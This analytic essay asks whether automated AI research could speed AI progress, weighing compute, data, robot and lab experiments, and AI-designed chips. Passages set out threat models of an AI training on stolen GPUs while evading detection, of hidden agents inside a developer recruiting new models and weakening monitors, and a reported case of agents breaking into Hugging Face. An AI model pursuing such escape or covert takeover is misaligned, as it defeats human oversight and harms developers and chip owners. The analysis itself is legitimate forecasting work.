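Stolen machines would probably be in many places, linked by ordinary internet connections that would make the usual method of training very slow. In that method, each group of chips works out how the model should change in response to its share of the data, and all the groups then combine their results before the next step. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each result takes up about 140 gigabytes, which takes about three hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A run with 100,000 steps would need about 35 years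 for communication alone.

Researchers have found ways to train models with much less communication between chips. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each group of chips take hundreds of training steps before it exchanges data with the other groups. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 35 years in the example become about 26 days. But each group still needs enough memory for the whole model and the extra values that training stores for each parameter. For 70 billion parameters, that is usually more than a terabyte, which takes about 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Very fast links have to connect those chips, so a thousand computers with one GPU each can't easily do the job of a thousand GPUs in one building.

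People have trained models over the internet in this way. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using up to 112 H100s in five countries. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave during the run. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5×10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only a thousandth of the run in the table. The participants in both projects were also volunteers who had powerful servers and wanted the training to succeed.

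Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. In much of the work, the model attempts tasks, and each machine can do this separately and send back only the text of its attempts. One well-connected cluster then uses the attempts to update the weights and periodically sends out the new version. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, this way in 2025. A system with one modest cluster and many stolen GPUs might therefore improve itself at some tasks, especially those where it can check its own answers.

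### Running copies instead

Running finished models is easier still. Each copy receives a question and returns text, which takes almost no bandwidth, and if one machine disappears, the others keep running. If each of the 10,000 chips generates 100 tokens a second, their combined output would be equivalent to that of about 170,000 AI researchers, using Chan and colleagues' measure of 500,000 tokens for up to a day's work. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

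The evidence on what those copies could achieve is mixed. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a test in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents handled the engineering well, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, partly because neither contained anything new. Clark also reports that an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, so AI systems may make progress without experiments where a proof is enough. But most AI research requires compute to test ideas, and chips used for experiments aren't available to run copies.

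In the worked example, where growth is proportional to compute to the power of 0.4, stolen compute helps a system acting alone much more than one that already has a large developer behind it. If 10,000 stolen chips were as useful as Anthropic's, a system that started with equally good algorithms would improve about 22 per cent as fast as Anthropic does with 450,000, which is far from negligible. Scattered chips would do worse, because they can't run large experiments, and the largest gains may come from methods that work only at scale. If the system instead worked for Anthropic and added the same 10,000 chips to the company's cluster, research would become less than 1 per cent faster.

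Copies might earn money and rent better chips with it. Clark quotes an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an H100 running an AI as good as a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. If a stolen chip earned that much, its earnings could rent 15 others at the current price. But Patel's point is that the price of compute would rise to match. The large profit would last only until legitimate companies bid for the same chips. Owners would also guard their chips more carefully if each one earned $250,000 a year.

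Detection becomes more likely as the operation grows. At $3 an hour each, 10,000 chips are worth $720,000 a day, and their owners would notice that customers' work was running slowly or that supposedly idle machines were using a lot of power. If owners found and recovered 5 per cent of the chips each day, half would be gone in two weeks. The system would have to take over 500 new chips every day to stay the same size, and each attempt would risk detection. It could save its work regularly so that losing a machine need not ruin an experiment, but replacing machines would take effort away from research.

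### Compute inside the developer

The best large, well-connected clusters for an AI system to use without permission are at AI companies, and may include the one it already runs on. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes how agents could take over an AI company from within. Giving her personal view in August 2026, she expected that within six months frontier agents would be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. The company would keep buying chips and training better models. The hidden agents could try to recruit each new model and weaken the systems meant to detect them, which would make the next model easier to recruit.

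Having the company do the training for them would let the agents avoid most of the difficulties with scattered machines. They wouldn't need to earn money, pass identity checks or train a model over the internet. The July agents got as far as administrator access to a research cluster, and they made little effort to hide from people.

The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI later found that, in the same test, its ordinary instructions and software reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In both cases OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards and already knew what to look for, and future agents might try harder to avoid the monitors.

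Even a successful hidden operation might not speed up AI progress. It would have to stay small to escape notice. If it took one per cent of the company's 450,000 chips, it would have 4,500, all diverted from work the company had chosen to do. The agents could influence what the next model tried to achieve, which may matter far more than speed. But to make that model arrive sooner, they would have to use the 4,500 chips for AI research, and use them better than the company's own researchers would have.

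## Physical experiments and new data

An AI system that could order experiments or buy data might learn things that it couldn't work out inside its cluster, since more chips can't supply facts that nobody has measured or written down. Language models have learned mostly from public text, expert demonstrations and practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. In biology or business, though, a model often has to wait for an experiment to finish or a customer to decide.

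### When public text runs short

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text are good enough for training. If trends continue, language models will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens.

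This tenfold range moves the date by only about three years if training compute grows four- to fivefold each year. By a common rule of thumb, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of compute, so the amount needed would roughly double each year. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Some languages have far less text. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI.

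Developers can generate as much text as they like. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, it could match the whole public stock of text in a month. But a model that trains mainly on AI-generated text can learn the mistakes in it. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) describes research at Oxford that found a gradual loss of quality, which some specialists call model collapse.

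Automatic checking can prevent much of this. In mathematics, a model can write many problems and solutions, and the developer keeps only the solutions that pass a check. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, a perfect checker keeps 100 correct solutions from 1,000 attempts. If the checker also accepts 5 per cent of the wrong answers, it keeps 45 of those too, and almost a third of the training data is wrong. If the model succeeds only one time in a hundred, the same checker keeps 10 correct solutions and about 50 wrong ones. A slightly unreliable checker therefore leaves the highest share of errors in the training data for the hardest problems, where the model has most to learn.

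Code and mathematics have unusually good checkers, and Chan and colleagues link recent progress in both to this kind of practice. Parts of AI research also have good checkers. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has since joined Anthropic, asked an agent to speed up the training of a small language model he had already spent months improving. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that in a week the agent cut the training time from just over two hours to 1 hour 39 minutes, and that Karpathy "didn't touch anything". The changes were ordinary adjustments that he had missed. The agent needed no new data from outside, because a computer could measure whether each change worked.

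### Agents that run robot experiments

When a robot practises a task, someone usually has to judge each attempt, put the objects back and decide what to change. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) handed most of this work to coding agents. Their team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight robot stations, each with two arms, several cameras and one GPU.

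People take part mainly at the start, when they choose the task and record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. A coding agent uses the recordings to write one program that scores an attempt and another that resets the scene. When the task is threading a zip tie, for example, the scoring program checks from two camera angles whether the strap has gone through the head. People assess the programs and the agent corrects them. After that, the agent can't alter them, so it can't raise its score by changing the test.

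The agents then repeat a cycle without human help:

1. An agent reads research papers and the logs of earlier attempts, and picks something to change.
2. It edits the code that controls or trains the robot, and produces a new policy, which is the program that turns camera images into arm movements.
3. The robot tries the task repeatedly, while the two programs score each attempt and reset the scene.
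4. The agent studies the results, keeps or drops the change, and shares its code with the agents at the other stations.

The main tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting a zip tie. The researchers report a success rate of 99 per cent, but the robot gets eight tries. It can respond to its previous failure, so the tries aren't independent, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill. If the tries were independent, a policy that worked only 44 per cent of the time would reach the same success rate. For the pins, the agents also had to reach a stricter target of 50 successes in a row.

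With one robot, the agents took about five hours to master the block task, and with eight they took about two. For the pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as many robots made the research a little over twice as fast. The number of tokens needed for a successful policy grew by a much larger factor than the time fell, partly because agents in a larger team spent more time reading each other's work and less time using their robots.

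A chart on the website for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project numbers 86 ideas from the agents for the pin task over about three hours. If eight agents shared the work, each idea took one agent about 17 minutes. The best idea shown, a penalty that keeps the policy close to demonstrated movements, added 10.8 percentage points to the success rate. A later change to the training settings added 0.9 points. Gains that small are hard to measure on real robots. If a policy's true success rate is 90 per cent, its score over 50 attempts will typically be off by about four points by chance.

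Simulation would allow many more attempts, but success in a simulator may not carry over to a real robot. All three coding agents that the researchers compared solved the block task in a simulator, but two failed at it on a real robot. Friction and the movement of objects vary between real attempts in ways the simulator left out.

Clark notes in *Import AI 463* that such a system can learn only tasks that it can score and reset automatically. A robot can pull a pin out and try again, but it can't undo a spilled drink or easily tell whether a patient is comfortable. More complicated tasks would probably need people again.

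ENPIRE improves a robot's skills and the code that trains it, but doesn't change the language models that run the experiments. The agents' notes on what they learned from the pins did help later agents with the graphics card, which is a small case of one improvement helping the next. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such systems and found that no physical study had yet isolated a gain from recursion. To show one, researchers would need evidence that lessons from earlier revisions make the next revision better, and that the improved system then helps to improve itself. Unlike software practice, physical practice also wears out parts such as grippers, and restoring an earlier version of the code won't repair them.

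### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

Experiments in biology are slower still. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way to make protein with molecular machinery taken out of living cells. GPT-5 designed the reactions, the laboratory's robots mixed, incubated and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

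Blotnick reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement* that the system tested 36,000 combinations of conditions in six rounds. The work took six months and cut the cost of a standard test protein to $422 per gram, according to R&D World. The companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that this was 40 per cent below the best previous cost, with 27 per cent more protein per litre.

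Each round covered about 6,000 combinations and took a month on average. A larger laboratory could have tested more combinations at once, but GPT-5 would still have had only a few chances to learn from one batch before designing the next. Money can buy more simultaneous experiments much more easily than it can shorten each one. By comparison, one ENPIRE agent could get through about 2,500 ideas in a month at 17 minutes per idea.

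Preparing the experiments takes time too. *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), from the American national laboratory PNNL, calls setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot "surprisingly slow". Researchers there built AutoLabs, an AI system that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for the robot. The system "still needs an expert in the loop", according to the title of Rock-Torcivia's *Inside AutoLabs* (2026).

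Whether such work speeds up AI depends on what it produces.

| Case | Time | Result | What it improves directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's agent | 1 week | Training time down 18% | AI research |
| ENPIRE, pins, eight robots | About 40 minutes after set-up | Near-perfect success | Robot skills |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 6 months | Protein cost down 40% | Biology |

Cheaper protein doesn't improve a model's training. The measurements could help a later model design biology experiments, and drug companies might pay for such a model, but that money would support AI development only through the ordinary revenue loop. ENPIRE's results contribute to AI more directly, because a robot's skills are AI capabilities and its recorded attempts are training data. But learning to put pins into holes doesn't make an AI better at designing algorithms. This skill would speed up AI research only where the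 research requires physical work, or if such robots could eventually help build factories.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Tom Reed, who used to be a researcher at GovAI, thinks that slow feedback will prevent automated AI research from quickly producing a system that is good at everything. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models become good at what they practise, and that for most tasks they have nothing to practise on. The internet contains a huge amount of actual code, but what it has on negotiating or running a company is mostly description and advice. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says that learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help where the relevant data don't exist.

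He also doubts that simulation can supply the missing practice. An AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether success in its own simulation would count as success in the real world. Even in coding, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular benchmark. He also draws on an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek that people reveal what they want through their choices in a market. Until somebody offers them the product, that information doesn't exist, so no simulator can include it.

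Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In his view, an isolated data centre would keep getting better at its own tests and would appear to approach superintelligence without gaining the corresponding ability. He expects real progress to require using AI throughout the economy, which would be slow and expensive.

The block task that agents solved only in simulation supports his concern about testing. His market argument applies to fewer cases. A company can't discover what its customers will want by thinking harder, but whether a reaction produces protein doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a good enough physical model could replace some experiments.

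Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. People can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed, so learning from much less practice must be possible. He thinks that if automated researchers found a learning method that worked for law, games and drug discovery, a small amount of real-world data might be enough to confirm that it worked elsewhere. Reed replies that researchers couldn't judge such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This disagreement is hard to settle before anyone has such a method.

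A stronger reply is that the software loop needs only skill at AI research, even if Reed is right about most other work. Reed himself treats coding as the main exception to his argument, and says Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. These companies can also test many research ideas on their own computers without waiting for a customer. If the loop did accelerate, the developer would have far more research labour to work on the data problem.

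Reed told Transformer that the shortage would slow AI research too, because research includes skills that people learn only through experience, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and producing chips. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he expects that developers would need months of recordings before they could start using them, and that their first attempt would fail. Chip-making isn't needed for the software loop, so that example doesn't answer the reply. Research judgement is a better example, because it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and any one company has few cases to learn from.

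Goodhart's law could also affect the software loop. A developer judges its next model partly by benchmarks, and a loop that improved only benchmark scores would soon stop improving research. The loop would need occasional tests on unfamiliar problems, but those might require far less outside data than learning every profession would. Outside data seems to matter more for how widely AI's abilities spread than for whether the loop accelerates.

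### Buying data

Transformer reports that AI developers' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Developers also generate data themselves, which by some guesses uses about 20 per cent of their compute. Purchased data is part of the data term in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration.

Lee (2026), in *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가*, a Korean article on data prices, collects some figures:

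| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| Reddit posts, licensed to Google | $60 million a year |
| News Corp articles, licensed to OpenAI | Up to $250 million over five years |
| Expert judgement | $75 to $200 or more an hour |
| Humanoid robot movements | $80 to $150 an hour to collect |

The licence fees come from press reports and the hourly rates from companies in the business, so all of them are approximate.

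Money can buy only a limited number of expert demonstrations. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, bringing AI to its present level in coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. At $75 an hour, ten billion hours would cost $750 billion for one profession, so developers have to be selective. According to Reed, one engineer at the company Mechanize spends a week building a practice environment to correct a single weakness in a model.

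Experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire for the security tests it needs. He warned that a developer that tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Robot data looks more affordable. At Lee's prices, a million hours of movements would cost $80 million to $150 million, less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. Recordings of people may be cheaper still. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes one company that reported training on more than a million hours of human video, and another that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into over 18,000 hours of data that robots can use.

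Private archives could fill some of the gaps in public text. Company records may show how people actually did a job, which Reed says the internet lacks, but their owners have to agree to share them. An AI could search for useful archives and estimate their value, but Hindustan Times suggests the AI may not be able to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers for some time.

The large AI developers seem to have spent much less on laboratory time and sensors so far. Yudkowsky imagined an AI ordering proteins from commercial laboratories by email, and GPT-5's work with Ginkgo comes fairly close, although people arranged the project and chose its goal. An AI with a budget could rent similar laboratories, or pay factory workers to wear cameras and motion sensors while they worked. Reed suggests that a developer might collect sensor data this way in its own factories, but he expects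 it to be slow and expensive.

An AI might choose data better than its developer does, because it could test itself continually and order demonstrations of exactly what it gets wrong. Choosing faster would save limited time, however, because the data would still take time to produce. If a developer takes a week to decide what data it needs and experts take three weeks to produce it, an instant decision would shorten the cycle by only a quarter. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 designed the experiments, and each round still took about a month.

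## AI that designs the chips it runs on

Chip design suits AI better than laboratory biology does, because most of the work happens on computers. Better chips would also give a developer more computing for the same money. The clearest example is Google, which designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and uses them to train its Gemini models. Two of Google's AI systems, AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve, have changed parts of those chips' designs.

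### AlphaChip

A chip has dozens of blocks, such as memory systems and control units, and thin wires connect the components in each block. Engineers call the job of arranging the components floorplanning. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as one of the most complex and time-consuming stages of chip design.

AlphaChip treats floorplanning as a game in which it places one component at a time on a blank grid and gets a score for the finished layout. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it trains on blocks from earlier TPUs before working on new ones, and it produces a layout in hours, while people take weeks or months. It places the large components, mainly memories, and other software places the far more numerous logic gates.

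Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, give its record on three generations of TPU:

| Chip | Final design sent for manufacture | Blocks arranged by AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 |

AlphaChip's layouts for the TPU v5e had wires 3.2 per cent shorter than those in human experts' layouts, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens up AlphaChip*. Google reports a wider margin in each later generation. But people still do most of the design work, as Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* points out.

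Shorter wires carry signals sooner and use less energy, but cutting the wires in ten blocks by 3.2 per cent doesn't improve the whole chip by 3.2 per cent. Even if it did, and Google replaced every chip it owned, research would go only about 1.3 per cent faster in the worked example where growth rises with compute to the power of 0.4. The weeks that AlphaChip saves may matter more than the shorter wires.

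### The dispute over AlphaChip

Some chip designers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. The system's creators published their results in *Nature* in 2021. In 2023 a group led by Cheng tested its own version of the method on other chips and questioned the original claims. In November 2024 Igor Markov, who works for the design-software company Synopsys, alleged in *Communications of the ACM* that the original research was irreproducible and selectively reported. He had also co-written an unpublished paper at Google in which simulated annealing, an older search method, did better than AlphaChip.

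Goldie and colleagues, who all helped create AlphaChip, reply that Cheng's group didn't test the method that *Nature* published. The group gave the system no practice on other blocks, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and used half as many GPUs. It also stopped training too early, and its test chips used much older manufacturing technology. The lack of practice is the most serious fault. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip took 48 hours without practice to approach a result that it reached in six hours with practice.

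*Nature* investigated the work and upheld it in an addendum published in September 2024. A Google committee had already rejected Markov's unpublished paper because the data didn't support the conclusions. Goldie and colleagues also complain that he didn't disclose that he had co-written the paper or that his employer sells competing tools.

Their reply is convincing about Cheng's test, but it leaves open whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives today. Their best evidence is an internal blind comparison from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The software licences forbid them to publish such comparisons in full. Google's growing use of AlphaChip is better evidence that the layouts are good, since its chip engineers had good reason to reject poor ones, but other methods might have worked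 as well. For AI progress as a whole, the difference at stake is a few per cent of wire length and some weeks of work.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name in which Gemini language models propose changes to a computer program, automatic tests check and score each version, and the next round of proposals builds on the most promising ones. The system can work on circuits because engineers describe them in code, usually in a language called Verilog.

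AlphaEvolve found unneeded bits in an important circuit for multiplying matrices and rewrote the code without them. Google checked that the new circuit still gave correct answers and added it to an upcoming TPU. Google gives no figure for any gain in speed or reduction in power use. Standard design software removes some redundant logic automatically, so Google might have got part of the gain without AlphaEvolve.

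The system's software improvements have clearer results, and Google could use them immediately on the chips it already had. The system found a better way to schedule work across Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It also made one matrix calculation in Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent because the calculation must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. A better circuit has the same limitation, since it speeds up a chip only to the extent that the old circuit was holding up the rest of the chip.

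A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". This is a feedback loop, since Gemini models improve the chips that will train later Gemini models. But the company still gave no figure for how much better the chips were, so outsiders can't estimate the strength of the loop.

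### Chip design elsewhere

Other companies have also used these systems. Google DeepMind reports that the chip designer MediaTek has extended AlphaChip for its most advanced chips. In 2026 the start-up Substrate used AlphaEvolve on its software for lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light. The software simulates how the pattern will come out. According to Google DeepMind, the simulations now run several times as fast, so Substrate can run much larger ones. This brings AI closer to manufacturing, but faster simulations don't make the factory's machines print faster.

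Researchers are also trying to get language models to write whole circuits. *EvolVE* (2026) uses evolutionary search, as AlphaEvolve does, to generate and improve Verilog. Other groups split the work among several agents or train models on the results of test programs. These methods suit Verilog because a computer can simulate a circuit and check its outputs. But a simulation covers only the cases somebody thought to test, and a circuit with correct outputs may still be too large, too slow or too hot to use.

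### From an idea to a working cluster

A better algorithm can be in use within days, but a better chip design has to go through a series of slow stages first. The times below are illustrative round figures for an advanced AI chip, and in practice some stages overlap.

| Stage | Months | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and circuit design | 9 | Thinking and simulation |
| Verification | 6 | Simulation and fixing errors |
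| Physical layout | 3 | Design software and engineers |
| First chips and packaging | 5 | The factory |
| Testing and corrections | 4 | The laboratory |
| Volume production | 5 | The factory |
| Installation | 4 | The data centre |
| Total | 36 | |

AI could help most with the first three stages, which take 18 of the process's 36 months. If AI made these stages ten times as fast, the whole process would still take almost 20 months. Even if they took no time, the process would take 18 months, so faster design can at most double its speed. AlphaChip works on only part of the three-month layout stage. Finishing that whole stage in a day would shorten the process by about 8 per cent.

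Verification may be the hardest design stage to speed up, because a fault in a finished chip may mean making the chip again. On the timetable above, another round of manufacture and testing would add nine months, whereas a developer can correct faulty software and rerun it the same afternoon. AI could help most by finding faults before manufacture, since avoiding another round would save three times as long as layout takes.

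After that, manufacturers and data-centre builders determine the pace. AI could analyse test results faster or suggest better machine settings, but silicon wafers still have to go through hundreds of physical steps. The delay depends on what has changed. Forethought notes that a factory can often start printing a new design from a company such as Nvidia immediately. If the improvement is in ASML's lithography machines, someone first has to build the new machines and install them in factories.

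Google shortens the gap between chips by overlapping their development. It sent the three TPU designs for manufacture 13 months apart, although Trillium, the last of them, was still Google's latest public TPU more than two years after the design was final. Overlapping produces new chips more often but doesn't let engineers learn from each one sooner. If each chip takes three years, engineers who start a new one every 13 months begin two more designs before the first is in service. Lessons from using the first chip come too late for the early decisions on those two.

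Better designs also improve a cluster only as fast as its owner buys new chips. If new chips are twice as good as the old ones but make up only a fifth of the cluster, the cluster gains 20 per cent. This limit matters little at present, because the world's stock of AI computing power has been more than tripling each year, so most of it is less than a year old. If purchases slowed, better designs would take longer to have an effect.

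### How much better chips could get

This loop could be strong even though it is slow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a 65 per cent chance that AI research on chip technology would accelerate by itself once AI did all the thinking. They explain the estimate in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note.

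Historically, each time cumulative research on hardware doubled, the computation a dollar buys doubled about five times. This is consistent with the finding that new ideas in semiconductors get harder to find. Suppose cumulative research doubles every ten years and computation per dollar doubles every two. Each doubling of research then brings five doublings of computation per dollar, but the industry needs more and more researchers to keep up that pace.

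The authors then make several adjustments:

| Adjustment | Hardware doublings for each doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Historical record, all research inputs | 5 |
| Count only thinking, assumed to be 60 per cent of inputs | 3 |
| Better chips also make each AI researcher more capable | 6 |
| Ideas get harder to find | 4 |

They lower the last figure further because some experts think chips are approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect it to be comfortably above 1, the threshold for acceleration. The 65 per cent is their judgement based on these figures. It leaves out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

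The second row is the weakest part of the estimate. The historical record combines physical experiments with thinking, and AI would multiply only the thinking. To separate them, the authors multiply five by 60 per cent to get three. This assumes that researchers who think twice as much, with the same test wafers, furnaces and microscopes, would eventually make chips eight times as good for the money. That might be true of architecture, where engineers can simulate most ideas, but it is hard to believe of new materials, which somebody has to make and measure.

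The assumption also fails for large increases. If automation multiplied the amount of thinking by 1,000, which is about ten doublings, the formula would predict 30 doublings of computation per dollar. The authors think physics leaves room for only about 20. Long before that, researchers would have more ideas than their laboratories could test, so extra thinking would add very little.

The result would still hold with one large error in the assumptions, but not with two. If thinking were only 20 per cent of the inputs, the figures in the table would be 5, 1, 2 and 1.3, and the last would still be above the threshold. If instead better chips brought in more AI researchers without making each of them more capable, the last figure would be 2. With both changes it would be about 0.7, and the loop would fade.

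Forethought estimates that chip technology could get about a million times better. The present kind of chip could improve only by a factor of 100. Going further would require a new technology that comes close to Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. This limit is about energy, while the estimate of returns is about cost, and a chip that used a thousandth of the energy could still be very expensive to make.

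### Two weak loops together

Chip research and algorithm research help each other. Better chips can run more AI researchers and larger experiments, and better algorithms make those researchers more useful to chip designers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of such fields, in which progress and automation in one raise the productivity of research in the others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these connections together are strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

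The simplest case has two fields, with AI doing all the research in both. As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, and now H is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. If the developer spends a constant amount on chips, its AI workforce is proportional to H · A. Take λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 for software, as in the earlier example, and λ = 0.2 and β = 0.5 for hardware. Then

growth rate of A = δ₁ · H^0.4 · A^(−0.1)

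growth rate of H = δ₂ · A^0.2 · H^(−0.3)

Each field slows down if the other stops improving, because its own exponent is negative. But suppose algorithms become four times as efficient while chips become twice as good. Software progress is then 2^0.4 × 4^(−0.1) ≈ 1.15 times as fast as at the start, and hardware progress is 4^0.2 × 2^(−0.3) ≈ 1.07 times as fast. Both speed up because the boost each field gets from the other's progress more than offsets the growing difficulty of its own problems.

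In this simple case, progress accelerates when the two fields' λ/β ratios add up to more than 1. Here the ratios are 0.8 and 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The table compares progress in each field alone with progress in both together. Each field starts at the same speed in both cases, with hardware improving 43 per cent as fast as software.

| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
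| Software, with chips fixed | 12.7 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 15.7 |
| Software, with chips improving | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 |
| Hardware, with algorithms fixed | 32 | 39 | 48 | 60 |
| Hardware, with algorithms improving | 27 | 24 | 22 | 19 |

Progress would accelerate, but it would take more than 18 years to become ten times as fast. By then chips would have improved a millionfold, the limit Forethought allows. After the first hundredfold improvement, the most it expects from present technology, progress would be only about twice as fast as at the start. The equations also assume that better chips arrive immediately. With a three-year delay, the developer would spend the first three years installing chips designed before the automation.

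Davidson and colleagues get a much faster result in a simulation based on recent trends in AI. If AI does all software research and just 5 per cent of research in other fields, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Such a small share can matter because software may need very little help from other fields. In the two-field example, the hardware ratio is multiplied by the share of hardware research that AI does. If the software ratio is 0.8, hardware has to add 0.2 to bring the total to 1. If fully automating hardware research would add 3, which is Forethought's figure for thinking alone, automating about 7 per cent of it is enough. If the software ratio were 0.9, about 3 per cent would be enough.

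The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the figure of 3, which is in doubt. Six years is also enough time for only two chip cycles of three years each, so an acceleration that fast would have to come mostly from software, helped by chips already on the way.

Tasks that AI can't do are another obstacle. If AI made 95 per cent of the work instantaneous, research could go at most 20 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 5 per cent. For research to go 40 times as fast, AI would have to automate half of the remaining work too. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation advances fast enough. In chip research, the remaining tasks will probably include the physical experiments, which are among the hardest to automate.

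Forethought puts the chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together at about 75 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for software alone. If the two loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be over 82 per cent, even without counting cases where two weak loops succeed together. Forethought chose a lower figure because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, if greater intelligence helps little with research, neither loop will be strong.

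### Advising chip companies or running them

Engineers could reject all the AI contributions to chip design described so far. AlphaChip's creators say it took them a long time to win the trust of Google's TPU team, even after the system was beating human experts on the standard measures. An AI in charge of the design team could have used its layouts straight away. On the 36-month timetable, though, caution about layouts adds little delay compared with a faulty chip. If skipping engineers' reviews saved three months but raised the chance of a nine-month repeat from 10 to 50 per cent, the average chip would arrive about 18 days later.

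Learning what chip companies know would probably help an AI more than being able to overrule their engineers. Forethought observes that much of this knowledge is held by individual specialists, who pass it on to apprentices and don't work at AI companies. A chip maker that buys advice from an AI developer may refuse to share its failed experiments or machine settings, because the developer also advises its competitors. An AI that ran the chip maker could learn from that information. But the chip maker could get much the same benefit by training a private model on its own records, and would have a strong commercial reason to do so.

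An AI that controlled a single company might not achieve much. Nvidia designs chips but relies on TSMC to make them, and TSMC relies on ASML's machines. An AI that ran Nvidia could finish a design early and then have to wait for factory capacity. To coordinate the whole supply chain, it would need influence over companies in several countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It might then save time by having the machines, the factory and the chip designed together, instead of waiting for each company to announce what it can offer, though companies already do some of this through ordinary partnerships.

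Running a chip company would also let an AI decide who gets the chips. It could send the whole output to one developer, or design chips that suited only AI research. That developer might get a large one-off speed-up, mostly from chips that would otherwise have gone to its competitors. Google already designs chips and develops AI, so it can make such choices without giving an AI any control. An independent chip maker would lose its other customers, so it has good reason to take an AI's advice on circuits but keep deciding for itself who buys its chips.

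## Robots, factories and power supply

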